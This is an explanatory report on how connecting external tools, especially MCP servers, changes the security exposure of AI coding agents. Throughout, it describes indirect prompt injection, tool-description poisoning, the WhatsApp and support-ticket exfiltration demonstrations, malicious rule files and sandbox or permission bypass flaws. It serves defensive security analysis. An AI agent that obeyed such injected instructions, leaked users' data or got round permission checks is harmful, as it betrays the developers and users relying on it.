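# Security exposure of AI coding agents with and without external tool integrations

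## Coding agents, external tools and three ways to compare them

An AI coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read and edit code and run commands over many steps. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent works through it on the developer's computer or a rented one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Both come with built-in tools, and developers can also connect them to outside services such as issue trackers, databases and monitoring dashboards, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

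Each connection to an external tool gives an attacker another target. People disagree about how much this adds to an agent's exposure, because an agent with no connections can already run commands on a developer's machine. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they are comparing different things under the same name.

### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself produces only text. The surrounding program, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the "agentic harness", turns some of that text into actions. It sends the model a context made up of the developer's request, standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model answers in plain text or with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs. If the developer's settings allow the call, the program runs it and adds the result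 to the context. The model then responds to the longer context. As Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains, this cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

In Anthropic's example, a developer asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model calls a tool to run the tests, which returns three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, runs the tests again and, once they pass, reports that it has finished. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls without the developer typing anything in between. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same loop of user input, tool calls and responses in Codex, and treats it as common to all AI agents.

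The built-in tools differ little between products. Claude Code has tools to read, edit and create files, to search them by name or content, to search the web and fetch pages, and to run commands in a shell, the text interface developers use to operate a computer. Other tools start helper agents or ask the user questions. Anthropic says of the shell, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The shell matters most for security because it lets the agent start almost any other program on the machine. These programs can usually also use the keys and logins that the developer has stored on the machine.

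Permissions limit what an agent or tool can read, change or run, and determine whether a person must approve it first. In Claude Code, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others and leave the rest to an approval prompt. When the program refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it is stuck. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky without asking anyone.

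Data access covers the files, records and secrets that the agent can read. It is separate from permission to act, because an agent that is not allowed to change anything can still read sensitive material.

### The Model Context Protocol

Before MCP, developers who wanted an AI application to use an outside service often had to write a connector for each pair. Linking ten applications to twenty services would take two hundred connectors, but only thirty pieces of software with a shared standard. Anthropic introduced MCP as an open standard in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. When the maintainers released a major revision in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP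 is plainly no longer niche, although downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

A harmless example of an external tool integration is a coding agent that reads an issue tracker, the shared list where a software team records bugs and requests. The Model Context Protocol project calls the coding agent's program the host. For each connection, the host creates a client, a component that maintains the link to a server. The server is a program that offers tools or data.

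Suppose a developer has added the tracker's server and asks the agent to build the feature in issue 212. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns one for reading issues, with a description in ordinary English and a specification of its input, an issue number. The host makes this available to the model. Claude Code saves space by first loading only the tools' names and the server's general instructions, then loading a full definition when the model needs it. The model produces a call with the number 212, the host checks the permissions, and the client sends the call to the server. The server fetches the issue and returns its text, which the host places in the model's context next to the developer's request. The agent then writes the feature with its built-in tools.

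Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, lets the model choose which tool to use. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't prescribe how applications should ask for approval. It requires applications to treat annotations, the optional labels a server uses to describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The tool's plain-English description is harder to treat with the same caution, because the model needs it to use the tool. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that models take in these descriptions as trusted context, so a malicious author can use one to steer the model. They add that the server providing the description has the same kinds of flaws as other code.

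MCP servers can be local or remote. A local server runs as a process on the developer's machine and typically serves one client. Installing one means running another person's program on one's own computer, much as with any software package. A remote server runs on someone else's infrastructure and usually serves many clients, which it identifies by tokens or keys. It runs nothing on the developer's machine, but its operator receives whatever the agent sends and can change how the server behaves without the developer installing anything. An MCP connection does not always involve a connection to the outside world, since a local server may connect to a distant service or may use only the local disk, like the file-system server in the project's own documentation.

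Two other kinds of add-on, skills and plugins, often come up in the same discussions. Anthropic defines a skill as a text file of knowledge, workflows or instructions that the agent loads when relevant. A plugin can bundle skills, MCP servers and other components into a package that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit, so a developer who installs one may connect a server without setting it up by hand. A skill opens no connection on its own, but its instructions can lead the agent to contact an outside service through the shell.

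### Prompt injection, exposure and risk

Most of this debate centres on indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a file, a web page or a tool result, to try to divert the agent from the user's task. In the tracker example, the attacker might be a stranger who comments on issue 212. The developer never sees the comment, but the agent reads it and may act on it.

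The weakness arises because the developer's request, the standing instructions and the stranger's comment all reach the language model in one sequence. The host can mark where each part came from, and AI companies train their models to give some parts more weight than others, but this training produces only a tendency, which can fail. Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way the database problem was.

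Separating instructions from data is even harder in coding work, because the data contains many instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request for a new button in an issue or the steps for running tests in a project's documentation. An agent that ignored every instruction it read would be useless for the job, so the model has to judge which ones serve the user's purpose. An attacker can exploit this by writing a comment that appears to serve that purpose.

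After a successful injection, the resulting tool call must still get past the permission checks, and the tool must reach something worth stealing or damaging. A system's attack surface is the set of entry points, channels and data through which someone could affect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, divide this surface in a way that applies directly to coding agents. They link an agent's access to files, shells, screens and programming interfaces with compromise of its environment. They list the MCP ecosystem, which they put at more than 10,000 public servers, separately, and link it with poisoned tool descriptions and attacks that cross from one server to another. Their review gives reasons to expect that external connections add exposure beyond what file and shell access already allow, but it doesn't measure how much.

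Exposure and risk also need keeping apart. Exposure is what could go wrong: which attacks are possible, and what they could reach. Risk takes in how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. For any one kind of attack it is roughly a product:

risk = chance that someone attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Two developers with identical agents, tools and permissions can face different risks. If one is writing a hobby game with throwaway test accounts and the other maintains software that handles payments, both are open to the same kinds of attack, but the second is a likelier target and has far more to lose. Laboratory experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, which estimates only the middle term of the formula. A setup can do badly in such a test and carry little risk because nobody has reason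 to attack it, while a project that is attacked every day can be at serious risk even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

### Standalone does not mean offline

In this report, a standalone agent is one that uses only its built-in tools, and a connected agent is one to which the user has added outside tools or services. A standalone agent can still reach the internet if the developer's machine is online, unless something blocks it. Claude Code with no MCP server configured, for example, can search the web and fetch pages. Through its shell, it can also send and receive data and run package managers, which download and install other people's code.

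According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, and on a developer's own machine a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system, typically confines it to the current project's files. Text written by strangers can still enter the context because OpenAI by default lets Codex search a stored index of web results instead of the live web, but commands that the agent starts cannot send anything out. For tasks in OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts run with full internet access, and then the agent takes over, by default without any. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the risks of turning access back on. For its own staff, OpenAI allows Codex to contact expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

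Agents called "standalone" can have very different exposure. One may be able to reach any address on the internet with the developer's own logins, while another works in a closed directory with no network access. Any estimate of how much exposure an external tool integration adds therefore depends on which kind of standalone agent is the baseline.

### Three comparisons

Arguments about whether MCP makes coding agents less safe tend to run together three separate changes.

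The effect of connecting is the change in exposure when a developer adds external tools to an agent that had none. Anthropic suggests adding a server when a developer is copying issues from a tracker into the chat by hand. At that stage, the developer chooses each piece of text and probably reads it. With the server, the agent can fetch any issue its credential gives it access to, including the comments, and it can also post and edit if the server offers write tools. The agent can therefore take in more outside text, reach more data and act in more ways.

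The effect of the protocol is the change in exposure when an agent reaches the same tools through MCP instead of direct function calls. For example, a company that builds its own agent might write the issue-reading function into the program and later move it to an MCP server. The tracker, the credential and the issues stay the same, and a malicious comment reaches the model either way. But the tool's description now comes from a server, which the specification allows to change its list of tools over time, and one more program may handle the credential. The difference is small if the company writes and runs the server itself, but could be considerable if it uses a stranger's server.

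The effect of substitution is the change in exposure when an agent switches from reaching a service through a command-line program to reaching it through MCP. Many developers have such a program for their issue tracker or code host, logged in under their own account, and the agent can run it from the shell. Replacing it with an MCP server can reduce exposure, for instance when the server uses a scoped token, a credential limited to certain resources and actions, such as only reading the issues of one project. The developer must also remove the old login to get this benefit, because otherwise the agent can still reach the service through the shell and the server only adds a second route.

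Confusing these comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a researcher shows that a planted comment in an issue can lead a connected agent to leak private code, and readers conclude that MCP is unsafe. The demonstration is good evidence that connecting an agent to the issue tracker adds risk, provided that the same agent would not have read the comment without the connection. It is not evidence that MCP itself is unsafe, since a direct function call would have delivered the same text. It also gives a developer whose agent already reads the tracker from the shell no reason to think the shell is safer.

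The title question is how connecting external tools changes an agent's security exposure. Answering it requires comparing the same agent before and after someone adds a tool. Findings about the protocol help explain where the effect comes from, and findings about substitution matter to the many developers whose agents already use outside services from the shell, but neither can replace that comparison. The result also depends on what the agent could already reach. Adding a remote server to a Codex agent that had no network access gives it a channel to the outside that its commands lacked. If an agent's shell could already contact any address, the same server adds one more channel to many, and the exposure changes mostly because of what the new credential gives access to and whose text the server brings in.

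## The case that external connections add most of the exposure

A coding agent with only its built-in tools works mostly on files that the developer and colleagues have put in the project. On one view, external connections account for most of the security exposure. A new server brings in text from strangers and code from another programmer, and it usually gives the agent access to an account it could not use before. Two servers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, because the same model reads what both supply.

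The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised this concern in May 2026 in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet for organizations adopting MCP. The agency writes that the protocol's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It compares MCP with early web protocols, which also left many safety decisions to implementers. Its general worries are that agents can call new tools while running, that one component accepts another's output without checking it, and that information leaks between tasks sharing a context. When it released the sheet, the NSA (2026) said that fixing individual components would not be enough, because small mismatches at any stage can build up into something an attacker can exploit.

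Academic writers reach a similar position from general principles. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) examine each part of an agent and argue that "capability expansion creates attack surface growth" in every one. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) apply this kind of analysis to MCP in *MCP-38*. They asked what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust at each point in the specification, and kept only threats with documented evidence that someone had carried them out, in a laboratory or in real use. They identified 38 categories of threat and argue that established security frameworks cover many of them only loosely.

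A long list of threats is evidence that connections open many routes, but it can't show that those routes create more exposure than the ones an agent already has. Some of the 38 categories also apply to agents with no MCP server. For example, Shen and colleagues include malicious instructions in files and web pages, which a standalone agent can read with its built-in tools.

### What a connection adds

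The most distinctive exposure that external connections add comes from tool descriptions, which models treat as trusted context. As the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Jumping the line* (2025), an application typically requests these descriptions when it connects to a server and passes them to the model, so the server can influence the model "without ever being invoked". An approval prompt that appears when the agent calls a tool comes too late to prevent this. The security company Invariant Labs named the technique tool poisoning in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Shen and colleagues add that the specification of a tool's inputs can also contain free text, which gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. Claude Code reduces the amount of such text in a session by loading full definitions only when the model needs them, but the server's general instructions still reach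 the model.

Tool results are a second route for attacks, even when the server is not malicious. A mail server working as intended will deliver a stranger's email to the model, including any instructions in it. This exposure comes from connecting the agent to the mailbox, whether or not the connection uses MCP.

Servers also have ordinary programming flaws. *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database OSV, describes one in a server for the messaging service WhatsApp. In older versions, part of the server accepted requests from other software on the same computer without checking where they came from. Any program running under the user's account could send messages as the user, read private files and send them out as attachments. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, points out that in an MCP setup these programs include other MCP servers and editor extensions,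 which the user may never have knowingly started. A flaw like this can be fixed with an update only if someone still maintains the server, and the NSA notes that many popular servers have been abandoned.

Some weaknesses appear only over time or when servers are used together. A server can behave well when the user approves it and change later. Servers can also affect one another even if they aren't connected, because the host puts their descriptions and results into the same context. The model may then follow instructions in one server's text when using another server's tools, or pass one server's data to another.

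### The WhatsApp demonstration

The NSA illustrates the last two weaknesses with an experiment from April 2025. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected an agent in the code editor Cursor to two servers. One, a trusted server, could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a harmless-looking tool that returned a fact of the day.

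The user saw an innocent description of the fact tool and approved it. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description that contained instructions for using WhatsApp. The application did not tell the user about the change. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent it to the attacker instead, along with the user's chat history. The agent did not need to call the fact tool, and the two servers did not communicate directly. The attack also did not require a bug in the WhatsApp server.

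Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box showed only the harmless beginning. Invariant Labs adds that a sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only supplied text, which the model followed using tools it had permission to use.

The researchers then removed the malicious server and had an outsider send the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read it while checking the user's chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder to get working. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, partly because AI companies train them to rank sources of instructions. If so, a malicious server can manipulate the agent more easily than a stranger who can only send messages, and part of the exposure comes from how MCP presents tools.

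These experiments are among the most favourable evidence for this view. The WhatsApp server supplied both the private data and the means of sending it out, and the attack instructions came either from the second server or from a WhatsApp message. Without these connections, the agent would have had no ready access to the chats and no account to send from. But Invariant Labs showed that the attacks were possible and did not report how often they succeeded, and it used models and products from early 2025. Part of the problem is also fairly easy to fix. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) recommends that applications show users the tool descriptions and alert them to any change. This would make the attack from the second server harder to hide, but would not prevent the attack through a WhatsApp message.

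### The NSA's criticisms and the current specification

The NSA based its criticisms on the November 2025 revision of MCP, which the July 2026 revision has replaced. Some of those criticisms no longer apply in the same form.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional, so developers can build a server that doesn't check who is calling it. This is a serious problem if the server is remote, open to anyone and holds private data. For a local server that communicates only with the program that started it, the lack of a login matters less than the credentials the server holds. Under the specification, such servers should take their credentials from the environment (the settings and keys already on the machine), so a local server can have as much access as the developer.

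A remote server that uses authorization must check that each token was meant for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also forbids applications from reusing credentials from one authorization service with another. These rules make stolen or misdirected tokens less useful, but they don't stop prompt injection, because a misled agent makes its calls with a valid token.

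The NSA criticizes MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection begins, and says many implementations don't separate reading from creating, changing or deleting. MCP still has no standard set of roles, but it does support scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token. One scope might allow reading files and another writing them. A server can specify which scopes an operation requires, and the application can request more later if a task needs them. A careful developer can therefore limit an agent to read-only access where the service supports it.

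However, the specification only recommends asking for as little access as possible. If the server gives no guidance for a particular request, the specification tells the application to ask for every scope on the server's general list. That list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but whoever runs the server decides what goes on it. The NSA is right that MCP does not guarantee narrow permissions, but MCP can provide them.

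The agency also found that many implementations log little or nothing, which makes it hard to work out what happened after an attack. The July revision makes this easier. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it standardises the names of the identifiers that let an investigator follow a tool call from the agent's program to the server and on to any other service the server contacts. Remote requests must also name the tool in a header, where a company's network equipment can read it easily. The maintainers are phasing out MCP's own logging feature in favour of general-purpose monitoring tools. None of the announced changes requires anyone to keep an audit log, so the NSA's criticism still holds.

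The NSA warned that an attacker could hijack a session and impersonate a legitimate application. The revision removes sessions from MCP at the protocol level, so each request stands on its own. A server that needs to remember something between requests can give the application a record to send back later. The security company Akamai warns that this creates a different vulnerability if the server trusts the returned record without checking it.

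The agency also objected that MCP servers can send requests to the applications connected to them, which reverses the usual arrangement. Under the new rules, a server may do this only while it is handling a request from the application. Both changes help only where developers have adopted the new revision.

The weakness behind the WhatsApp demonstration has changed least. An application can subscribe to notices that a server's tools have changed, but the July changes do not require it to ask the user for approval again. The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires applications to obtain explicit consent before calling any tool, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The WhatsApp user had consented to sending a message without seeing all of it.

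The labels that servers attach to tools can't fill this gap. The defaults are cautious, since an unlabelled tool is treated as one that may destroy data and interact with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. Rules for servers restrain only people who intend to follow them, so the application or the user has to protect against hostile servers.

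### The lethal trifecta and the issue tracker

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An agent whose tools give it all three can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, collect private data and send it to the attacker.

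Willison objects to MCP because it "encourages users to mix and match tools from different sources". AI companies promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do the same for a combination of tools that a user puts together. A single MCP server can also supply all three abilities, as GitHub's did in a case from May 2025. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

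A developer may connect an agent working in a company's private repository to the company's issue tracker, where customers' support emails automatically become issues. In 2025, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on this setup, using Cursor with the issue tracker Jira and the support system Zendesk. Willison reported in August of that year that an instruction hidden in a support ticket led the agent, at least some of the time, to find an access token in the repository and send it to an outside website. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that MCP servers, particularly those connected to untrusted data, "present a serious risk to users".

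Before anyone connected the tracker, the agent could already read the company's private code and any secrets that developers had left in the repository. The tracker may add confidential customer reports, but the attacker in Zenity's demonstration did not seek any data from the tracker.

The tracker most affects the agent's exposure to untrusted content. A standalone agent may also read text written by outsiders, in the project's software packages or on web pages, but an attacker has to get a malicious package into the project or a malicious page in front of the agent. Once the tracker is connected, the attacker can email customer support and wait for a developer to ask the agent about the resulting issue. This takes less effort and makes it easier to choose the victim.

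An agent's network settings determine whether it could already send data out before the tracker was connected. In Zenity's demonstration, the data left through a web request, not through the tracker. An agent whose shell can contact any address can make such a request without a tracker. If the agent's commands have no network access, as in Codex's default setup, the tracker may provide a way to send data out by letting the agent post a reply that the customer can see. If the tracker server can only read issues, an outside customer would not receive data this way, although the company operating the tracker would still receive the agent's requests.

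Theft of this kind requires all three abilities at once. A connection that supplies the only missing ability makes the attack possible. If the agent already had all three, the same connection gives an attacker another, perhaps easier, route. The trifecta identifies the first case well but is less useful in the second, because it doesn't measure how much easier the attack has become.

It also leaves out sabotage. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files or insert a flaw into the code needs only the tracker's untrusted text and the agent's built-in ability to edit files. The attack requires neither private data nor a way to send it out, so removing network access would not prevent it.

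### The missing comparison

The main reply to this view is that its best-known source does not make the comparison the claim requires. The NSA assesses MCP deployments in general, and its examples include a travel-planning assistant and systems that query health records. It compares none of them with a coding agent that has no external connections. To say that connections add most of an agent's exposure is to say that this share is more than half:

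share from connecting = (exposure when connected − exposure when standalone) ÷ exposure when connected

Exposure is not really a single number, but the formula shows what the argument is missing. The NSA's sheet describes part of a connected system's exposure but does not describe or quantify a standalone agent's. It supports the claim that connections add exposure, but doesn't establish whether they add most of it.

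A standalone agent can have all three parts of the trifecta. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor that needed no connection beyond the agent's own web access. A malicious web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect code and credentials and send them out through a browser that the tool controlled.

In April 2025, Willison wrote that the weaknesses were "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself", since they arise whenever a model has tools and reads untrusted text. In September 2026, Willison commented that there is "almost no reason" to use MCP with a terminal agent that has unrestricted internet access, because the agent can call services directly. For more restricted agents, Willison recommended MCP as an easier way to control which services the agent can reach, withhold keys from it and record what it does. So someone can accept the trifecta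 argument and still think MCP is the safer way to connect a restricted agent to a service it needs.

The view is most convincing for an agent that starts with very little access. If an agent works offline on code the team wrote itself, connecting it to a tracker that takes in customers' emails creates nearly all of its exposure to outsiders. The view is much harder to defend for an agent that already browses the web and runs commands with the developer's own logins.

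## The case that the agent is already exposed without them

The opposing view is that external connections add comparatively little risk because so much harm is possible without them. A standalone agent can read the project's files, run commands and use logins stored on the developer's computer. An attacker who misleads it can steal code, plant a backdoor or take over the developer's accounts.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer design for coding agents, divides the effects of an agent's tools into reading files, writing files and running commands. Running commands is the broadest, because an unrestricted command can contact the network, read secrets, install software or rewrite a project's history with the developer's permissions. An agent that can run such commands already has two parts of Willison's trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out. An attacker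 only has to add the third, untrusted content, by getting text in front of the model.

### Routes that need no connection

Much of that text can come from the repository. Agents read documentation, code comments and file names, and anyone whose changes the project accepts can write in all three. Many agents also automatically load rule files, which contain standing instructions for work on a project. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that all eight loaded rule files from the project folder, seven of them without telling the user. Three also sent the model a list of the project's files with every request, so an instruction hidden in a file name could reach the model without anyone opening the file.

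An attacker who controls the project's settings may not need to mislead the model. A repository can contain configuration files that the agent's program reads at startup, and some settings name commands to run. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper for the security company NCC Group, explains that the program should not act on such settings until the developer has agreed to trust the folder. After that, vendors generally treat a malicious setting as the developer's responsibility. Plaskett points out that this leaves a risk for anyone who doesn't fully review the settings files in a downloaded project.

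Most projects also use dependencies, which are packages of code written by other people. A malicious package can contain text for the agent to read and code that runs when the agent builds or tests the project. Test results also go back to the model, so an attacker can put instructions there too. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of agents working in poisoned repositories, found that attack success rates varied by up to a factor of 4.5 depending on the task. Agents were especially vulnerable when running tests. Attacks often succeeded and agents rarely flagged them, because they treated the planted files as part of the project's infrastructure.

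Built-in web tools bring in text from people who have no access to the project. Seven of Lee and colleagues' eight agents had a tool for searching the web, fetching pages or displaying them. Two also had built-in tools for reading issues or pull requests on a code host, so a stranger's comment could reach the model much as it would through an MCP server, even with no external tools connected. Web tools can also send data out, since a page request can carry information to whoever runs the site.

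The harm from a misled agent can extend beyond the developer's machine, because the keys stored there often give access to accounts with a code host or cloud provider.

### NCC Group's white paper

Plaskett reviewed the graphical and command-line versions of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex that developers run on their own computers, as they stood in May 2026. The review focuses more on ways to run code or commands than on data theft. It excludes plugins and MCP servers, and Plaskett calls the risks of MCP servers "already well known".

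Even with those exclusions, the paper lists 29 previously reported flaws. Ten let actions bypass permission checks, often because the program wrongly classed a command as harmless. Six allowed escape from a sandbox, five let an agent overwrite sensitive files, and four let code run before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. The other four concerned connections to unapproved addresses and links that open an agent from a web browser. Flaws in one agent often turned up in another because the companies had made similar design choices.

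Two of the 29 involved Cursor's handling of MCP configuration or installation links. An agent that supports MCP can therefore have flaws in that support even if the developer has never connected a server.

The list is good evidence that permission checks and sandboxes are hard to build correctly, but weaker evidence of how exposed a developer is today, because the paper mainly covers flaws that vendors have since addressed. The counts also depend on where researchers looked. Nine of the ten permission flaws were in Claude Code, which may partly reflect how much attention it has received.

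Default sandbox settings differed widely in May 2026. The command-line version of Claude Code ran without a sandbox unless the developer turned one on, and no sandbox was available on native Windows. Cursor's graphical version on macOS had a sandbox by default, and the agent could write files and run programs in the project inside it without asking. But Cursor did not ask whether the developer trusted a new folder, and its list of pre-approved network hosts included sites where anyone can publish content, which an attacker could use to send and receive data. Plaskett describes Codex's sandbox without giving its default, but it is on by default according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026.

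Some of these defaults have changed, though Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands, and built-in file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. The larger change came on August 14, when Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user, the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans.

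Cursor moved in the same direction. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that records changes to software documentation, noted on June 23 that Cursor now described Auto-review, its own classifier-based mode, as the default. Cursor's *Run Modes* still describes a sandbox that stops terminal commands from contacting arbitrary addresses. Tech Dev Notes' June 26 copy of Cursor's security page shows the folder-trust question still off by default. In September, however, Cursor's documentation also stated that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, which is hard to reconcile with Auto-review being the default.

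### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt helps only if someone reads it. Plaskett describes user fatigue as a major concern because people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading them. This problem, usually called approval fatigue, led vendors to add sandboxes and automatic classifiers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe, but users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

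Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but the company was arguing for its use. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, because they were in a test environment. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers became less careful as sessions went on. Many real users avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

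In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help. Among developers aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits.

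Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A short command may run a long script whose contents the developer never sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases involving both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

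Approval fatigue makes a standalone agent more exposed than its permission prompts suggest, but it affects connected tools as well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were most likely to skip close review when an agent asked to use the internet, external APIs or connected tools. 36 per cent often approved these requests without close review, compared with 21 per cent for requests to read secrets and other sensitive files.

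### Two experiments from 2025

Lee and colleagues studied eight agents by intercepting messages between the agents and their models and examining how the programs worked. They found 15 security issues and combined some of them into complete attacks, most of which could start from malicious web content. These attacks could run any command in five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four. They worked with default settings and without the user's approval.

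The result counts products in which an attack was possible and doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. When Lee and colleagues published, vendors had fixed two of the issues and assigned them public identifiers. They had dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the attacks required the user to start a task that brought in malicious text. Lee and colleagues objected that searching the web or copying a repository is ordinary work.

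*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks through rule files worked. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the kind of rule files that developers download and share, loaded each file into Cursor or GitHub Copilot alongside a real project, and asked the agent to restructure the code. The 314 instructions covered 70 known attack techniques. The researchers set both products to run commands without asking, and counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if it did not complete the attack.

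When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 67 and 84 per cent of attacks succeeded on each of five projects. The researchers also compared products and models on one of those projects, where success rates ranged from 41 per cent for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83 per cent for Cursor's automatic setting. Attempts to explore the system succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Attempts to send data out succeeded 56 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from only nine instructions. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 90 per cent of successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

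The test's design helped the attacker, because the developer had already imported the malicious file and nobody had to approve a command. The attack's success also depended heavily on wording. In a smaller test, two ways of rewriting the instructions reduced the success rate from 15 in 20 to one or none. Approval prompts would not have solved the problem, however. When the researchers had the agent write malicious actions into the project's code, 88 per cent of runs produced a file containing them, and a developer might later run that file as part of normal work.

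Both experiments used products from 2025, which vendors have since changed a good deal. Lee and colleagues turned off approval in one agent by exploiting its unprotected configuration files. In 2026, Plaskett found that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all tried to protect their configuration files while running. Anthropic now also screens text from files, web pages and tools for signs of injection.

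Newer models also appear harder to mislead. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 attacks in July 2026, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex with automatic review, 5.8 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But these attacks came through a browser tool, so they don't show how current agents respond to malicious rule files, which are harder for an agent to suspect because it is supposed to follow them.

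*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes later flaws in several products that let a malicious repository run code, in some cases before the developer saw a warning. It also cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4 per cent of 3,984 shared skills, which developers can import without connecting an MCP server. The paper reports no new success rates, and those from 2025 are out of date, but repositories and imported files remain a route for attacks.

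### From a high baseline to a small increment

This evidence shows that a standalone agent can be badly exposed. It doesn't show that connecting the agent to external tools adds little risk, because none of these studies measured the same agent before and after connecting it to an MCP server. Plaskett left out MCP servers because their risks were already well known, so their omission doesn't imply that those risks are small.

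External tool integrations can add risk even when the standalone agent is already highly exposed, because they can increase both the number of attempted attacks and the harm a successful one does. They add less where the agent is already close to fully exposed. An attacker who can already run any command on a computer gains little from a second way to run commands on it. Likewise, if 84 per cent of attacks already succeed, a new route can raise that rate by at most 16 percentage points.

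Suppose a developer opens one poisoned repository a year and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of working. That averages half a successful attack a year. The developer then connects the agent to a support system that brings in 100 malicious messages a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of working. This adds an average of one successful attack a year, which triples the total. These numbers are invented, but they show that attacks can have a high success rate without connections and adding one can still greatly increase the number that succeed.

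Connections may well bring more injection attempts, because a support system or mailbox keeps delivering new text. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 article that an injection can arrive at any time through the live data a connected assistant reads.

The argument also assumes an agent with broad access to begin with, which a Codex agent with default settings does not have.

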